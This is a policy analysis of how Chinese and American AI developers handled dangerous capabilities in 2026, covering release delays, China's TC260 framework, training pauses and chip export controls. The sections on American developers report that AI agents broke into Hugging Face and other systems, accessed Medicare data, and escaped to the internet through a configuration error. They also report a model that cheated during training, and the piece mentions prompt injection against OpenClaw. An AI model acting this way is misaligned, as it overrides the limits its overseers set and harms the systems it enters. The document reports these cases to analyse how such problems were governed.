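Foreign criticism came early enough to have contributed to the delay. On 8 July the American testing centre CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which rated the model's safeguards and security as "mixed". Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested. The Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai a D- the same month. But none of these organisations is known to have asked for a delay, and Z.ai has not cited them as a reason for it.

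OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the best-known criticism on 17 August, when he warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai had announced the hold three days earlier, so his warning could not have prompted it. The warning could still have extended the delay, but it did not.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is a better explanation. In the spring, Anthropic had restricted Mythos to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Z.ai also gave access first to selected security partners, published a count of the flaws its models had found, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It compared GLM-5.3's scores with those of Anthropic's models. The two plans are similar enough that Z.ai probably borrowed part of Anthropic's.

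Z.ai did not keep the model restricted, however, which would have been the most burdensome step. It has a principled case for this. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, guardrails prevented American models from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," Z.ai wrote in a post quoted by Axios. Defenders who cannot get into an American company's trusted programme do get some benefit from a model they can run themselves. Z.ai acknowledged in the same post that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were public.

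The imitation may have been of American practice in general rather than of Anthropic in particular. OpenAI had restricted work on its Astra model a week earlier because of the model's hacking ability, and the Chinese press covered this.

A request from a Chinese regulator would be the simplest explanation for the delay, but there is no public evidence of one. Officials may well have known what the model could do, because 雷峰网 reports that the flaws the model found went to China's national vulnerability database for repair. But a regulator that objected in principle to publishing dangerous weights would probably not have been satisfied after two weeks, with refusals that outsiders quickly got around. The facts would fit a private request for a short pause to let Chinese software makers repair their products first, but they would also fit no request at all.

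Z.ai has been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January, so its managers also had investors to consider. According to Interconnects, benchmark scores have a very direct effect on the share price. Announcing that a model is too capable to release immediately makes the company look good, and Z.ai could publish the scores without the weights. Investors therefore have a reason to like the delay, but nobody has reported that they asked for it.

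Commercial timing is the explanation with the most evidence for the delay in releasing the weights. Once the weights are public, other companies can offer the same model on their own servers, often at a lower price. Z.ai controlled all access to GLM-5.3 for two weeks. It sold coding subscriptions at $18 to $168 a month from the first day and opened the API nine days before it released the weights. The licence condition for very large cloud companies could also serve both security and commercial purposes, since Z.ai decides what its security review covers and could use it to keep out a strong competitor.

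Yet the delay also put Z.ai at a disadvantage, because the company competes partly by being fast and open, and DeepSeek had launched an updated model the night before. If Z.ai had only wanted two weeks of exclusive sales, it could have waited without publicly saying that its product was good at hacking.

The most likely explanation combines several of these. The unexpected test results gave Z.ai a reason to hesitate, American companies had shown what a cautious release looked like, and the commercial benefits offset nearly all the cost of a short delay. Foreign criticism may have contributed, but nobody can point to anything it changed. The delay would be more significant if Z.ai also delayed its next dangerous model, published the test results, and showed that a bad result could postpone a release.

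### Moonshot, ByteDance and China's export controls

There is less evidence on other Chinese developers. Moonshot AI has put limits on offensive cyber work in its Kimi models, but it is unclear from public tests how much difference these make. CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which also tests the ability to build attacks. In a joint evaluation, American and British testers found that K3 did not run code of its own choice on a target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so in an average of 20 tasks. Only Moonshot could say whether K3 did badly because the company held back its training in this area or because the model was simply less capable, in which case the limits would not explain the result.

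ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has created a safety department. The department could matter a lot if it has its own staff and computing power and can stop a launch. It is not known to have delayed or changed a model, so for now it counts as an organisational change.

China's AI export controls could affect releases much more, though for reasons that have little to do with safety. In July, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities were considering tighter controls on advanced AI models, after meeting with large technology companies about limiting foreign access to the most capable ones. But at the Shanghai AI conference that month, heads of Chinese laboratories said the government was not pressing them to keep weights closed. Graylin and colleagues suggest that the laboratories had not yet heard about the plan, that officials disagreed about it, or that it was narrower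 than a general move away from open weights. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 a few weeks later.

A Chinese export control that covered model weights would stop open releases altogether, because people in any country can download openly released weights. Some American critics of open weights would get what they wanted, but they could not claim to have caused it, since Beijing would be acting to keep a strategic technology from its rivals, much as Washington does with chips. Under such a control, a developer could still sell a dangerous model inside China, which a safety rule would presumably forbid.

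### The three versions of the TC260 framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024, is the easiest place to follow Chinese official thinking about dangerous models. The first version separated risks inside AI systems, such as biased data or unreliable models, from risks in how people use them. It already covered the risk that AI could help people with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also said that a future system could copy itself, acquire resources and try to take control from humans.

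Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. It gave more attention to open-source models, because their defects spread to everything built on them and criminals can retrain them. It added social effects, including job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots that imitate people. It made preventing a loss of control one of its general principles and proposed grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

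TC260 issued a third version in 2026. The committee's language about advanced systems has become more specific and now covers AI that improves itself.

Several of these ideas resemble foreign ones. Self-copying and power-seeking were among the red lines that scientists signed in Beijing six months before the first version. Grading by use resembles the European Union's AI Act, and the weapons risks resemble those in American safety frameworks. But TC260 had mentioned self-replication and biological weapons in a technical document that February, before the scientists met. It also presented the first framework as carrying out an initiative that Xi announced in October 2023, before the Bletchley summit. Chinese experts were reading the same research as foreign experts, which may be enough to explain the overlap.

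The framework has stayed voluntary, but some of its contents have become binding, mostly those about what the public sees. The first version called for labels on AI-generated material, and labelling has been compulsory since September 2025. Rules on chatbots that imitate people took effect in July 2026. The framework may not have caused even the labelling rules, since the Cyberspace Administration published its draft of them only days after the framework's first version and must have been working on them already.

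China has moved more slowly on rules for the most dangerous risks. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks and stronger safety supervision, but it does not set a test that developers must pass before release. In March, TC260 created a working group for AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The priorities TC260 published in April, as listed by AI Safety in China, include agents, guardrails and the grading of AI applications, but no separate standard on weapons or loss of control.

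Government-backed testing also falls short of its plans. In February, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new categories.

Two legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai have proposed a permanent centre to assess open-source models and sort them by how capable they are and how far they could spread. GLM-5.3 would probably belong in the highest category, for models that pose serious threats if malicious actors get hold of them. The proposal has no official standing, but under such a system Z.ai would have had to satisfy an outside assessor before publishing the model's weights.

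### Safety as a compliance duty

Graylin reported after attending the Shanghai conference that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than a research priority of their own. They follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Several people also told him that American chip limits left them with less computing power for testing.

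The rules mostly concern content. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it normally has to complete a security assessment and register the service. Under TC260's 2024 requirements for such services, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights. Testers draw at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. A company facing this test will focus on preventing politically awkward answers. It gains nothing from finding out whether the model can take over a server. The requirement is also aimed at services for people in China, so it does not clearly apply to weights on a foreign website.

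However, Triolo, who attended the same conference, believed Chinese thinking about safety had changed a great deal in a year. He was describing institutes such as Shanghai AI Laboratory more than commercial developers, so he and Graylin could both be right. Z.ai is a partial exception among the companies because it delayed GLM-5.3 without any known order to do so.

Chinese regulators can also act quickly on problems other than content. OpenClaw, a program that lets AI agents operate a user's computer, spread rapidly through China early in 2026. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of security risks in some versions. In March the national computer emergency response centre warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the program into leaking data, and the Ministry of State Security published a guide to using it safely. TC260 then drafted a practice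 guide that covered the program from installation to removal. Officials did not need pressure from abroad to take these steps, because many Chinese users had installed the program and officials could see what might go wrong.

This suggests that most outside pressure on Chinese developers will have to go through the Chinese government. A laboratory that treats safety as compliance has little reason to add a test because a foreign institute graded it badly, but it will run the test if its regulator demands it. Graylin expects proposals about AI escaping human control to make little progress with the authorities, and thinks joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse has better prospects. The response to OpenClaw supports his view, since it began with specific faults in software that Chinese people were using.

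Foreign customers and other AI companies could still influence what Chinese developers do. Chinese developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so foreign customers could ask for test results before they buy. Companies also copy each other, as Z.ai apparently did. Both kinds of influence work best on paid services, where the developer still controls the model. A foreign bank can ask Z.ai for evidence about the service it pays for, but it has no such leverage over the release of free weights.

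TC260's new working group is probably the most useful place to start on the release of weights. Zhou has suggested that countries recognise each other's evaluation results, and the group is already working on agents and guardrails. American or British testers could offer it the methods they used to get around GLM-5.3's refusals, with results that Chinese engineers could reproduce. If the Cyberspace Administration then required developers to pass a test based on these methods before publishing weights, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek would all have to run it, including on smaller models like Flash.

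## American developers after the agent incidents of 2026

American developers held back more than Z.ai did in 2026, and no regulator is known to have ordered them to. OpenAI twice paused training of its most advanced models and shelved a release. Anthropic halted some tests and training, and later delayed work on its next model. Most of these steps followed incidents in which the companies' own agents entered outside systems without permission.

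In the best-known incident, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July and also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026). In June an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic disclosed three incidents involving its Claude models on 30 July. A few days later Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. All of these models were being tested or trained at the time, not working for customers. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

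### What the companies did

The companies themselves gave the reasons in the table, except those for the shelved release, which come from press reports. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which the model learns from a very large dataset.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Reason given |
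|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI stops its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then restores this work piece by piece | Hugging Face incident |
| August | Anthropic pauses outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Its own incidents |
| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and holds its largest planned run | Hugging Face incident; hacking ability of its Astra model |
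| 12 September | Anthropic promises to admit embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI says it will do the same | Faster AI progress; Hugging Face incident |
| 20 September – 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A research model gained internet access |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
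| 30 November (announced) | Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model until January and pauses general releases of new advanced models | Need for stronger safeguards |

### The first pauses

OpenAI gave two reasons for its August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and both concerned its own models: the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability. Political pressure increased after the pause. Senator Josh Hawley opened his investigation of OpenAI in September, and a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed the consumer protection and competition agency's wider inquiry into AI companies only on 30 September. Axios reported that the FTC had started its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the company may have known about it earlier.

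OpenAI would have had good reason to pause training even without criticism, because continuing under the same safeguards risked another break-in. Publicity better explains why the company was open about the attack than why it paused. Hugging Face had reported the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter private.

OpenAI wrote that the changes came with "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August but made the monitoring a standing requirement, so the monitoring is a more lasting change than the pause. Both the cost and the requirement are known only from OpenAI's own account.

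Information from a competitor did more than anyone's criticism to prompt Anthropic's first steps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledges that OpenAI's disclosure led it to investigate. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after that disclosure, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. The earliest incident had happened in April and gone unnoticed for about three months. Casar told Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

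Anthropic then paused the outside evaluations and resumed them under stricter rules, including live monitoring and, by default, no internet access. But several measures described in the same post came before the summer, so neither the July disclosures nor the reaction to them prompted those measures. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model learned to cheat. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring. The spring effort largely left out evaluations run by outside partners, where the incidents disclosed on 30 July took place, and Anthropic changed those evaluations afterwards.

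### The employees' letter and the outside evaluators

By the end of August many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for more coordination over the speed of AI development. Because leaders signed too, the letter was more than staff pressure on management. No company could deliver the coordination it called for alone. At OpenAI, Altman said pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Employees probably helped put the subject on the agenda at both companies, but no public account shows that the letter changed a particular decision.

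Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the letter's phrase in the title of his essay of 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's.

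Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei argued for acting now because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage.

A less flattering explanation is commercial advantage. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it commercially and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubted that the industry should police itself at all. A leader can gain from a slower race, but it is awkward to invite in evaluators who may report incidents before a share sale. OpenAI, which Karpf describes as losing to Anthropic, also agreed the same day. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported Amodei too but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could keep new capabilities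 from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, which is voluntary and legally unenforceable, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The two companies had promised to admit evaluators 17 days earlier, so the accord cannot have caused that promise. The promise may instead have influenced the accord, since Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry.

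Amodei also says that competition for staff spreads safety practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates mention such practices because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He had earlier complained that OpenAI gives its evaluators less access than it promised, and he now makes the same complaint about Anthropic.

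### The second pause and the shelved model

OpenAI paused training in September after another failure of its own. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident, set teams of agents to look for other ways out, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access. OpenAI, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, said training resumed 11 days after the pause began. The research groups METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs.

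OpenAI's pause began on 20 September, before the Australian prime minister revealed the Medicare breach and the White House accord was reached. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. Whether the breach or those earlier incidents prompted the pause, OpenAI was reacting to what its agents had done.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to judge. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Giving up a planned release is costly, and it is close to what a company is expected to do under the Seoul commitments when it cannot control a model's risks.

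By late September, however, OpenAI faced a Senate investigation, the FTC inquiry and an angry Australian government. Releasing a model with the same fault that had caused the summer's break-ins would have been very hard to defend. The test results are enough to explain the decision, but political pressure may have made managers less willing to take the risk. None of them has publicly said which mattered more, so by Pape's standard we can't determine how much outside pressure contributed.

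### Australia's complaint

Of all foreign governments, Australia's had the clearest effect on American developers. OpenAI learned in August that its model had accessed non-public Medicare statistics on 18 June. It did not tell the government until 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach later that month and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. OpenAI said its model had not accessed personal health records.

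At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and called the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties even when it did not fully understand what had happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that the company had already told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. OpenAI was also setting up a local taskforce and said it would support rules making disclosure compulsory.

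This closely matches Australia's complaint, but the complaint does not explain all of it. A company can warn a government within 48 hours only if it detects the breach quickly and then decides to report it. Kwon attributed the quick warning to real-time monitoring, and OpenAI had announced its expanded monitoring on 18 August, before it told Australia about the Medicare breach. OpenAI had also called for mandatory national safety rules in the United States on 9 September, so its support for regulation was not new either.

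Australia's influence was probably on OpenAI's decision to report incidents. Kwon said OpenAI's staff had treated the Medicare breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts instead of calling ministers, and that the company had learned to inform people "even with partial information". He was speaking to politicians he needed to satisfy, but the New South Wales warning is some evidence that OpenAI meant it. OpenAI risks little beyond embarrassment by reporting, and two months is too short to show that the change will last. A legal duty to report would be more reliable, and Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) that one was under consideration.

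Terman's research on shaming helps explain why the complaint worked. Australia is a friendly country, and it was objecting to harm to its own systems. It also had something to offer, because AI companies want it to relax its copyright law so they can train models on books and music. But Australia wants investment from the same companies, which limits how hard it is likely to push. It is not known to have asked OpenAI to stop training or withhold a model, and Altman declined to attend the hearing.

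### The Security Council and Chinese criticism

Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. The Associated Press reported that they warned of the dangers of AI, so the companies were pressing governments to act rather than the reverse. OpenAI's second pause was already under way. No developer is known to have changed a test or a release because of the briefing.

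Chinese calls for American companies to disclose more have had no visible effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts of the changes they made in August, and neither account mentions China. The outsiders who did obtain more information were mostly American legislators, Australian politicians and the evaluators. Beijing would have a better chance of obtaining information by asking about a particular breach of a Chinese system, as Australia did about Medicare, than by making a general demand that American companies could dismiss as a rival's criticism.

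### How Beijing and Trump answered the call to slow down

Beijing rejected Amodei's September proposal within two days. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

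Amodei had given Chinese officials an easy reason to refuse. In his essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's computing power. American agencies had also just accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China's commerce ministry denied the accusation.

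Amodei may have needed these demands to reassure American readers that a slowdown would not hand China the lead. If so, he made his plan acceptable in Washington by including terms that made it unacceptable in Beijing. Chinese officials were concerned about the risks, however. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for a system to prevent and manage them, and within two weeks Beijing agreed to the incident channel.

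Trump did not want to slow down either. On 13 September he played down the calls for his government to intervene, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". By the next day he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. When he signed the accord two weeks later, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. In November he spoke of joint guardrails with China but repeated his line about winning. Over these three months he accepted voluntary controls on companies and a channel to Beijing, but he still opposed slowing American developers.

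### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's next step was its longest known delay, and Amodei said no incident had caused it. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused general releases of new advanced models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future AI, and this wait could grow over time.

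The delay will last at least six weeks, and Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

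In February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, so no existing promise required this delay. Amodei presented it as a demonstration of the principles he wants Congress to write into law, which include outside audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He was therefore acting partly to influence domestic politics, but legislators had not ordered the delay. Hours later, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans.

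Anthropic had already raised $81.3 billion in its first public share sale on 19 November, so the announcement could not lower the price it received. It could still lower the share price afterwards, and Anthropic could lose customers by releasing a model late.

### Whether a pause in one country moved the other

No Chinese developer is known to have paused training because OpenAI or Anthropic did. Z.ai announced its delay of GLM-5.3 four days before OpenAI announced its first pause in reinforcement learning, so it cannot have been responding to that announcement.

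The American pauses gave Chinese companies little to respond to. OpenAI's two pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, too short to change the competition much. OpenAI did not ask anyone in China to do the same, and it announced the end of the second pause three weeks after training had resumed. Anthropic's delay is longer, but Chinese developers had only just heard of it at the start of December. If one of them postponed a training run in the coming months and cited Anthropic's example, that would be the first good evidence that restraint can spread from one country to the other.

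American developers did not make their pauses conditional on Chinese restraint either. Anthropic put off its next model without any matching step by a Chinese company, even though Amodei still called a full stop "infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. Competition with China seems more likely to shorten American companies' pauses than to prevent them.

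Disclosure may spread among AI developers more easily than a pause in development. OpenAI's report in July led Anthropic to search its own records within two days, where it found break-ins it had missed for months. No Chinese developer is known to have published the results of a similar search. Washington could ask for one through the AI dialogue, and Beijing could agree without slowing any company down or accepting Amodei's views on chips.

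## Competition: chip export controls and the talks

In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep powerful chips from China and to seek Chinese cooperation in slowing AI down. The US government has similarly tried for years to restrict China's computing power while proposing talks on safety. It announced another round of restrictions on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

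### From buying chips to renting them

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department released the first broad controls on selling China advanced chips, computers that contain them and the means to make them, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by selling China versions with slower connections between chips, because connection speed was one of BIS's measures. In October 2023 BIS replaced that measure with one based on a chip's processing power relative to its area. BIS also extended the controls to weaker chips and more chipmaking equipment, and applied the licence requirements to 43 countries to prevent resale, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

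Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that fitted the new limits. The Trump administration effectively banned H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which is much stronger. BIS formalised this on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences, but now considers each application on its merits. An exporter may send China at most half as many units of a chip as it ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must check the chips' performance. The conditions also cover who will use the chips, but not how the buyer tests its AI models.

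Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them legally in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover the provision of computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

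The November rule is meant to end most of this renting. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. A foreign data centre that already has the chips also needs permission to start providing such access, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is roughly the computing power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

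The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent was therefore asking China to cooperate on AI safety while his department cut off China's access to rented chips. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, attributed the rule to the controversy around Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of chip controls who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. If Doshi is right, the rule's timing had little to do with the AI talks.

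### Trading chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" exchange, the United States would ease its controls on advanced chips and China would commit to stronger AI safety measures. Singer argues that the United States should reject such a deal now, as it did in 2024.

Suppose Washington licensed 100,000 advanced chips, and Beijing promised that Chinese developers would test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons before publishing its weights. The chips would arrive within a year and speed up training immediately, but the tests would happen one release at a time for as long as the deal lasted. If a developer skipped a test in the second year, Washington could refuse further licences but could not get the chips back. Licensing 10,000 chips each time a developer published test results would limit the loss. It would not address the other main American objection, that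 a developer can run every promised test and still use the chips to train models for hacking or for the military.

China would be taking a risk too. Washington banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months, so a Chinese company that relied on licensed chips could lose its supply just as quickly. Graylin and colleagues report that people Graylin met in Shanghai in July were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

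It would also be hard to agree on terms, because China buys few of the chips the United States is offering, and its developers most want the ones being withheld. Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the best chip China could license, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them as the country tried to build its own, according to The Straits Times. Trump has suggested that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

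The request Graylin heard most often was to take Chinese companies off American sanctions and export-control lists. He proposes removing a few non-sensitive companies as a conditional trial. He accepts the sceptics' view of Beijing's motives but thinks a deal is worth making if it improves on the present situation and gives each side something to check. Removing a company from a list is easier to reverse than a shipment of chips, because Washington could put the company back. The trial would help AI safety only if the conditions included a specific act, such as publishing a test result.

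So far the two governments have traded chips for minerals instead. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding in which Washington held off new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing to the United States. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also linked the resumption of H20 chip sales to China to a deal on rare-earth magnets. As long as Beijing can bargain for chips with minerals, it has little need to offer safety tests.

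### McGuire's case for maximum pressure

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 Beijing summit, Chris McGuire proposes a dialogue limited to AI safety, with export controls off the agenda. Washington would meanwhile close every gap in the controls, including the renting it restricted in November.

McGuire thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about criminals with dangerous models. In his view, it will not accept serious limits as long as it believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. If the American lead grew quickly and Chinese leaders saw American AI as a threat, they would want an agreement that restrained the United States even modestly. They would comply for fear that Washington would catch them cheating and retaliate. He rejects loosening export controls, which would rely on Chinese goodwill, as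 well as waiting for a disaster to force an agreement, as in an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis.

McGuire's own historical example fits this argument badly. He points out that American and Soviet nuclear negotiators achieved nothing until the missile crisis of 1962, and he credits the crisis with the hotline and partial test ban that their governments agreed on within nine months. But the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union throughout the years before the crisis, and that lead had not produced an agreement.

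China's halt to nuclear tests in 1996 partly supports him, since China was far behind when it accepted that limit. But Johnston did not find that a threat explained the decision, so the halt is not an example of pressure working.

McGuire also says that any agreement reached today would be impossible to verify, but he expects better American models to help Washington detect cheating later. He does not explain how a better model would reveal that a Chinese laboratory had skipped a test. Washington also has less reason to accept limits on itself as the American lead grows, and Trump would have to offer those limits when he thought he was winning.

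### How the size of the lead changes incentives

McGuire estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in AI and thought much tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He also wrote that models double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead makes the leader's models four times as capable, an 18-month lead about 23 times, and a 24-month lead 64 times. These multiples show why he calls two years an eternity in AI, but they depend on one rough growth rate holding for the whole period.

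The gap also varies widely between tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, nearly matched the best American models at finding software flaws but not at exploiting them. China is much further behind in chips. Chinese engineers told Graylin that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the leading ones, and McGuire expected China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026.

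The gap in models is smaller partly because Chinese developers have not depended on Chinese chips. Graylin found that they still trained their most advanced models largely on foreign hardware, through partners abroad. If the November rule works, the gap should widen over the next year. If the gap doesn't widen, either enforcement has failed or Chinese developers have found other ways to keep up, such as more efficient training or larger clusters of weaker chips.

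A delay for safety uses up a larger share of a small lead than of a large one. If Chinese developers keep working at the same pace, Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model uses up about a sixth of an eight-month lead, but it would use up only a thirteenth of an 18-month lead. This is the best safety argument for the controls, because a longer lead makes it easier for American companies to stop and fix a problem. The argument assumes that they would spend the extra time on safety, but they might use it to get further ahead.

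Beijing has reason to see the same pause differently, because the United States would still be eight months ahead after both countries stopped for six months, and the controls could then widen the gap. McGuire notes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. An official who thinks this way will see an American request for restraint as an attempt at containment, even if the Americans making it are sincere.

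### Why Beijing distrusts controls and safety talk together

Chinese officials described the November rule as a breach of faith. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "a typical act of economic coercion", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. Neither cited a published American promise about chips. They may have meant the tacit understanding over minerals.

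Several Chinese contacts told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power, because developers who are short of it are more likely to cut corners on safety. They therefore doubt the motives of Americans who ask for caution while withholding chips.

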